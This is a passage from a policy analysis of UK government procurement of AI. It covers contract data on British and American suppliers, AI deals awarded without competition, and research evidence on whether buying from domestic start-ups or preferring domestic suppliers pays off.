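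*A New National Procurement Policy Statement*, by Re:State, a think tank that opposes such mandates, goes further than Paxton. It argues that suppliers add the cost of every extra requirement to their prices, and that the burden is greatest for small and new firms, some of which stop bidding. That is probably right about paperwork, but a requirement to train people also produces trained workers. Whether that is worth the higher price depends on how many of the jobs and placements would have existed anyway.

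For each contract of £5 million or more, departments should set at least one target for social value and publish the supplier's performance against it every year. Buyers may hold poor performance against a supplier when it bids again. Respondents to the consultation had complained that buyers do not always check whether suppliers keep their promises, and 70% of those who answered supported publishing results. The new competitions start in 2027, so most of the first annual results will probably not appear until 2028.

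## Who wins public AI contracts and whether buying from domestic start-ups works

A private data company estimates that British companies and American companies have each won a little over £2 billion of public AI contracts since 2018. The government does not publish its own estimate. None of the ten biggest suppliers is a start-up.

### What the totals count

Tussell, which sells data on government contracts, searches the titles and descriptions of published contracts for AI-related words. *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (Piggott, 2026) reports 2,224 such contracts between January 2018 and 12 October 2026, worth £5.2 billion.

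| Year | AI contracts | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 28 | £63 million |
| 2019 | 66 | £25 million |
| 2020 | 85 | £75 million |
| 2021 | 155 | £1.15 billion |
| 2022 | 220 | £124 million |
| 2023 | 258 | £424 million |
| 2024 | 338 | £582 million |
| 2025 | 520 | £1.18 billion |
| 2026, to 12 October | 554 | £1.54 billion |

The jump in 2021 comes from a single £1 billion supercomputing contract between Microsoft and the Met Office, the national weather service. That contract makes the Met Office the largest buyer, with £1.03 billion. The MoD follows with £604 million, DSIT with £526 million, the Cabinet Office with £489 million and NHS England with £384 million. The MoD and NHS England together account for about a fifth of the total, not counting what hospital trusts buy themselves.

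The tracker's keyword search has probably counted one large building project as AI. Its fourth-largest supplier is Hochtief, a German construction group, with £300 million, which is also Blackpool Council's total. The search will also miss AI that a contract's description doesn't mention. Piggott admits that deciding what is AI is "highly subjective", and Tussell's own publications give different figures. Ben Pollard (2026), in *Public Sector AI Market Analysis 2026*, counts 435 contracts worth £699 million for 2025, far below the tracker's figures for that year.

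The tracker's contract values also differ from actual spending. For example, it lists Palantir's NHS platform contract at £182 million, little more than half of what the contract may cost.

Tussell assigns each supplier to the country of its ultimate owner, or of its headquarters if Tussell can't find the owner, so Google DeepMind would count as American. British suppliers have won just under £2.2 billion and American suppliers £2.28 billion. The Met Office contract makes up nearly half of the American total. A few months earlier, American suppliers were almost £1 billion ahead.

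### What is known about small firms and British firms

There appears to be no published figure for SMEs' share of AI contracts. The nearest figure is their share of the £19.1 billion public sector technology market, which was 12% in 2024-25, up from 10% five years earlier, according to *Tech SMEs in the Public Sector Market* (Pollard, 2026).

Across all industries, SMEs received 21% of direct procurement spending in 2025, which Tussell calls a six-year high. Their share was lower in the NHS and central government, the two parts of the state that matter most here. Fife Chamber's *Procurement Spend with SMEs Hits Six-Year High* reports 16% for the NHS, much the same as in 2020, and 10% for central government, down from 13%. The peer who spoke in July gave 16% for central government, so the two counts presumably use different methods. The Cabinet Office told an MP in February that it held no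 central record of each department's share, so it could not resolve the difference (Parallel Parliament).

Ministers have also given little information about the nationality of suppliers. In March 2026 an MP asked for the total value of the government's AI contracts since July 2024 and the share that had gone to firms with headquarters in the UK. Ian Murray, a minister at DSIT, replied on 16 March, the day before the Mais Lecture. He gave no figures, only the addresses of two websites where buyers publish their contracts (Parallel Parliament). Two days later, Kanishka Narayan answered a question about DSIT's own agreements but left out its service agreements (Parallel Parliament).

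Ministers therefore began a policy of buying more from British AI companies without publishing how much the state already bought from them.

### The £5 billion for British firms

On 19 June 2026 the UK government made its main claim of success, that it had awarded £5 billion in contracts to "British firms" since March. Further down, the same announcement describes this as a "£5 billion surge" in contracts for "British founded-firms", which is a different group. It does not list the contracts, explain how officials chose them or give the total for an earlier period, so nobody outside government can check whether there was a surge.

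The claim also covers much more than AI. Its examples include roadside vehicle recovery, and the only sum the announcement gives for AI is £1.8 million for six British organisations developing tutoring tools.

Defence figures give a rough baseline. The MoD awarded £17 billion in contracts to UK-based suppliers and £3 billion to suppliers abroad in the year to June 2025, according to *Non-UK defence firms net higher average contract award from MoD* (Thomas, 2025). UK-based firms therefore won an average of about £4.3 billion a quarter from one ministry, so £5 billion from the whole government in about three months would be unremarkable. The MoD's awards vary a lot, though. Defence Online (2026) reported at the end of March that the ministry had signed only £4.9 billion in contracts since October 2025, with 94% going to British-based firms, and £5 billion looks better against that slower period.

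Both comparisons count any firm based in Britain, including the subsidiaries of foreign groups. They also show that defence money went mostly to UK-based suppliers before the policy began. These suppliers won 89% of defence contracts by number between July 2024 and April 2026. UK Defence Journal's *UK firms win 89 percent of defence contracts since July 2024* warns that this figure overstates their success, because foreign firms win fewer but larger contracts. A fairer test will be the ministry's total spending with UK industry, which rose by 3.2% to £34.1 billion in 2025-26, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Record breaking defence spending with UK industry rises above £34 billion* (2026). That year ended just after the Mais Lecture, so it can serve as a baseline for 2026-27.

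### AI contracts without competition

Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) reported in November that public bodies had signed more than 280 AI deals, worth over £500 million, without any competition since Labour took office in July 2024, and that another 42 had only limited competition. Sell to State, a procurement data firm, supplied the data and ran the keyword search. The count leaves out both orders under frameworks and contracts without an AI keyword, such as the MoD's £240 million deal with Palantir, so the true number is higher.

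The law did not require a tender for 60% of the contracts. Good Law Project blames the value thresholds, which it says go as high as £5,193,000, but that figure applies to defence building works. The highest threshold for software is £415,440. If 170 of the deals were below the thresholds, together they were worth about £70 million at most. Most of the money must then have gone through larger contracts, for which the buyer would have needed an exemption or a specific ground for a direct award to avoid a tender.

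The largest deal in the data is a contract the Cabinet Office signed in October with KPMG and Ernst and Young to train civil servants in AI, leadership and management. If Tussell also counts it, the contract may partly explain how British suppliers caught up with American ones, since KPMG is now the third-largest supplier in the tracker. British consultants, rather than British AI companies, would then have benefited.

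Many of the other deals went to American companies such as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. But one was a £12 million contract between the MoD and Adarga, a British start-up, for a military AI platform. Buying quickly from young British firms would lead to more contracts like this. According to Good Law Project, the Cabinet Office did not explain why public bodies were awarding so many AI contracts without competition.

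### Why speed and open competition pull apart

An open competition takes time, so a buyer in a hurry will prefer a company it already knows, and that is seldom a start-up.

*The UK Procurement Act one year on* (2026), by the Open Contracting Partnership, which campaigns for better procurement data, reports that small or medium-sized firms were among the winners of 61% of contracts awarded through open tenders in the Act's first year, but only 36% of direct awards. The difference may partly reflect what buyers purchase in each way. Still, it is a reason to doubt that skipping competitions will by itself help small firms. The group also found that tenders with a single bid cost about 7% more than those with several.

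However, more competition can also lead to overruns and delays. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2026) studies a rule that made American defence buyers advertise contracts online if they expected them to exceed $25,000, comparing contracts just above and below that threshold. Advertising brought in about 60% more bids and cut prices by 6%. But cost overruns became 7% more likely and delays 8% more likely, mainly in services and complex purchases, because advertising attracted weaker firms that bid low. For the most complex purchases, the overruns cost more than the buyer saved.

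Small businesses were also 14% less likely to win the advertised contracts, the opposite of the British pattern. This may be because the American contracts were worth only $10,000 to $40,000, and buyers may have been giving them to small local firms they knew. Large direct awards in Britain tend to go to large suppliers.

A hospital AI system is a complex service, so the American result gives some support to officials who want to invite a few good firms instead of advertising to everyone. But the American buyers had to accept the lowest price, whereas a British hospital can score bids on quality, which should rule out some of the bad ones. It can also test products during the competition, although this takes longer.

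### Evidence on the state as an early customer

The best studies examine the American Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, under which federal agencies pay small firms to develop new technology. Officials rank the applicants and fund them from the top until the money runs out. Firms just above and just below the cut-off are very similar, so if the winners do better later, the award is probably the reason.

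*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) applied this method to the Department of Energy. In an earlier version of the study, a first award of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. Winners also had more patents and revenue. The published study concluded that the award probably did not work by signalling to investors that the firm was good. This matters because ministers and Sovereign AI stress the value of a public contract as a reference that a start-up can show to others.

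It is also doubtful that the energy department was a customer. According to slides on the study published by the National Academies, the awards carried no prospect of later procurement. The result is therefore better evidence for giving young firms money, which Britain can do through grants, than for buying from them.

Defence is a better test, because the armed forces may go on to buy what they have paid a firm to develop. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, studied 2,283 firms that applied to the US Air Force between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. The Air Force ran conventional competitions, in which it specified what it wanted, such as a coating to replace silver paint on aircraft, alongside open ones, in which firms could propose anything they thought it might need.

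Winning an open award of about $50,000 raised a firm's chance of a later defence contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, compared with a sample average of roughly 17%. It raised the chance of venture capital by 12 points and of a patent by 8.9 points. Conventional awards were three times as large but had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. They only made firms more likely to win further research awards. American policymakers were already worried about firms that relied on such awards and sold little.

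Anduril, now a large maker of military drones and software, won an open competition in 2019. The open competitions attracted younger firms, but this does not fully explain the result, because firms that had previously applied to conventional competitions also did better in open ones. Howell and colleagues think the open approach worked because firms could show the military how to use technology it did not know about, and because winning could lead to a much larger contract.

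These results should carry over to the British army fairly well, because the MoD is also the main buyer in its market and UK Defence Innovation already runs an open call. British winners have less to gain, though, because the American defence budget is far bigger. The study measured whether the military bought from the winners again and did not test whether soldiers were better equipped.

A hospital, however, can't offer anything like a national defence contract if a trial succeeds. The study still gives Sovereign AI a reason to keep its NHS challenge as broad as it is, even if this makes the bids hard to compare.

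### What Britain's own research contracts achieved

Britain copied the American programme in 2001 with the Small Business Research Initiative, through which public bodies awarded £788 million between 2008 and 2020. The MoD and its innovation agency ran more than a third of the competitions. *An Evaluation of the Small Business Research Initiative* (2022), which consultants wrote for UKRI, the national research funding agency, found that firms with an award increased their staff by 9.4% more in 2019-20 than similar firms without one. It found no statistically significant gain in turnover or productivity over the same period.

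This is weaker evidence than the American studies. The researchers lacked data on applicants who had narrowly missed an award, so they compared winners with firms that had not applied. Firms that apply for research contracts may simply be more ambitious than those that do not.

The evaluation estimates benefits of £1.53 to £4.07 for every pound spent. The lower figure relies on sales reported by 237 winning firms, a small minority of which made most of the sales. The higher figure assumes that each winner kept 11 extra workers for three years and counts everything those workers produced as a gain. Most of them would have had other jobs, so £4.07 is almost certainly too high.

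Some of the firms' answers fit poorly with the theory of the early customer. Only 31% said that anyone had bought the product they developed. Firms that thought the department intended to buy it reported no greater effect on turnover than the other firms.

Two of the evaluation's cases show how the MoD and the NHS differed as customers. Horiba Mira, a British engineering company with a Japanese owner, used a defence award to develop software for a driverless supply vehicle, and the MoD's innovation agency then bought three of the vehicles for £2.3 million. Open Bionics, a British start-up, used an NHS award to develop an artificial arm for children. The NHS did not buy the arm, so children who relied on the NHS had to do without it. The award still helped the company to grow. It sold the arm privately in Britain and abroad, and its revenue rose from £100,000 to £800,000.

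UKRI could not quantify the benefit to public services because most departments had not kept the data. A literature review for the evaluation, also from UKRI (2022), found the same gap in other countries. Researchers have measured the benefits of these programmes to companies much more often than the benefits to the public bodies that pay for them, which matter more to a hospital deciding whether to take part.

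One good study specifically on AI, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023), looked at Chinese facial recognition companies that sold to the police. Contracts that gave a company access to a lot of surveillance video led it to develop significantly more commercial software than contracts that came with little data. Access to public data may therefore help an AI company more than the fee does, but the NHS has good reasons to restrict what suppliers do with patients' records. The MoD could probably share data from its sensors more easily, though often only with security-cleared staff and on MoD computers.

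### Evidence on preferring domestic suppliers

The research on domestic preference is less encouraging, although little of it concerns technology and none of these studies looks at AI start-ups.

Since 1933 the Buy American Act has required federal agencies to buy goods made in the United States, with some exceptions. American parts must also make up at least half the cost of a product's components. In *The Increasing Cost of Buying American*, Bombardini, Gonzalez-Lira and colleagues (2024) used federal contract records and a trade model to estimate that the law supports 50,000 to 100,000 manufacturing jobs, at a cost to the American public of $111,500 to $137,700 per job. A plan to raise the minimum share of American components to 75% by 2029 would add about 41,300 jobs, at a higher cost of $154,000 to $237,800 each.

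Industrial policy might justify this cost if the law protected industries that become more productive as they grow. Bombardini and colleagues found little sign that it protects such industries. Even when they rearranged the protection in their model to favour them, the result was a gain of only $3.69 per person and a loss of 13,700 jobs.

The study covers factory goods, so it is a better guide to AI hardware than to software. A software company can supply a second hospital for much less than the first, so growth is more valuable to it than to a furniture maker. The main estimates also leave out industries that matter to national security, so they are of little use in judging whether an army should pay extra for a supplier it can rely on in a war. They do give hospitals reason to be cautious about paying extra to create jobs.

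A milder policy gives domestic firms an advantage in the scoring. With a 5% preference, a local bid of £1.04 million beats an outside bid of £1 million, and the buyer pays the extra £40,000. *Why taxpayers should fear the Buy Canadian policy*, published by the Montreal Economic Institute, a free-market think tank, cites studies that found such a preference in California raised total costs by 1.4% to 3.6%. It also cites a finding that each additional bidder for American transport contracts cut costs by 8.3% on average.

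These figures come from public works, where bidders offer much the same thing and price matters most. AI products differ more, so a hospital forced to choose from fewer suppliers may lose more in quality than in price. An open preference of this kind would also usually be unlawful in Britain for contracts above the thresholds. None of these findings shows whether favoured firms later win customers without help, which is what ministers want for AI start-ups.

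### The case for the policy

The best economic argument is that officials try fewer new products than would be good for the country. They may get the blame if a product fails, while most of the benefit of a success goes to the public and to other buyers who learn from the trial. *The role of procurement in delivering mission-led government* (Paxton and Davies, 2025) describes this bias towards the status quo and adds that officials often overestimate the risk of losing a legal challenge. The Tony Blair Institute's *Reimagining Procurement for the AI Era* (2024) argues that buyers choose familiar suppliers because they seem safer, but that this exposes the state to another risk, dependence on one company that can raise its prices. The report proposed a new agency to buy technology faster, some 19 months before Livermore described his taskforce.

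On this view, a central fund that pays for first purchases corrects a fault in the system. The Air Force results support it, at least for defence.

These arguments apply to start-ups from any country. A hospital that is too cautious to buy from a start-up in Leeds is also too cautious to buy from one in Lyon, and its patients would benefit equally from either. Ministers need another reason to prefer the Leeds firm, and they have two plausible ones. Skilled staff and know-how are more likely to stay in Britain if the company does, and a foreign government can't order a British company to cut off the service. The second reason is much stronger for an army than for a hospital, and weaker for both if the product depends on an American model.

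### The case against it

The strongest objection to the policy is that it uses one budget both to provide public services and to support British AI companies. A hospital that pays more for British software, or accepts a worse product, has less to spend on patients. The government could instead support AI companies with research grants, as the US Department of Energy did with good results, and let hospitals buy whatever works best. Preferences for domestic suppliers also tend to outlast their purpose. The Buy American Act is over 90 years old, and governments keep tightening it even though it does not target the industries that would benefit most.

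Supporters can reply that grants don't make buyers less cautious, and that a start-up's engineers learn things on a hospital ward that they can't learn in an office. They can also point out that Britain has done nothing on the scale of the Buy American Act. The Sovereign AI scheme has awarded £5.1 million so far and can spend at most £180 million. Even if it failed completely, it would cost little compared with the £1.54 billion of AI contracts that Tussell counted in less than ten months of 2026.

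A new British supplier might also save the state money even if it doesn't win the contract. If Palantir expects a serious rival for the NHS platform in 2027, it has a reason to offer a lower price. But this works only if the British company is good enough to win and the NHS is willing to choose it.
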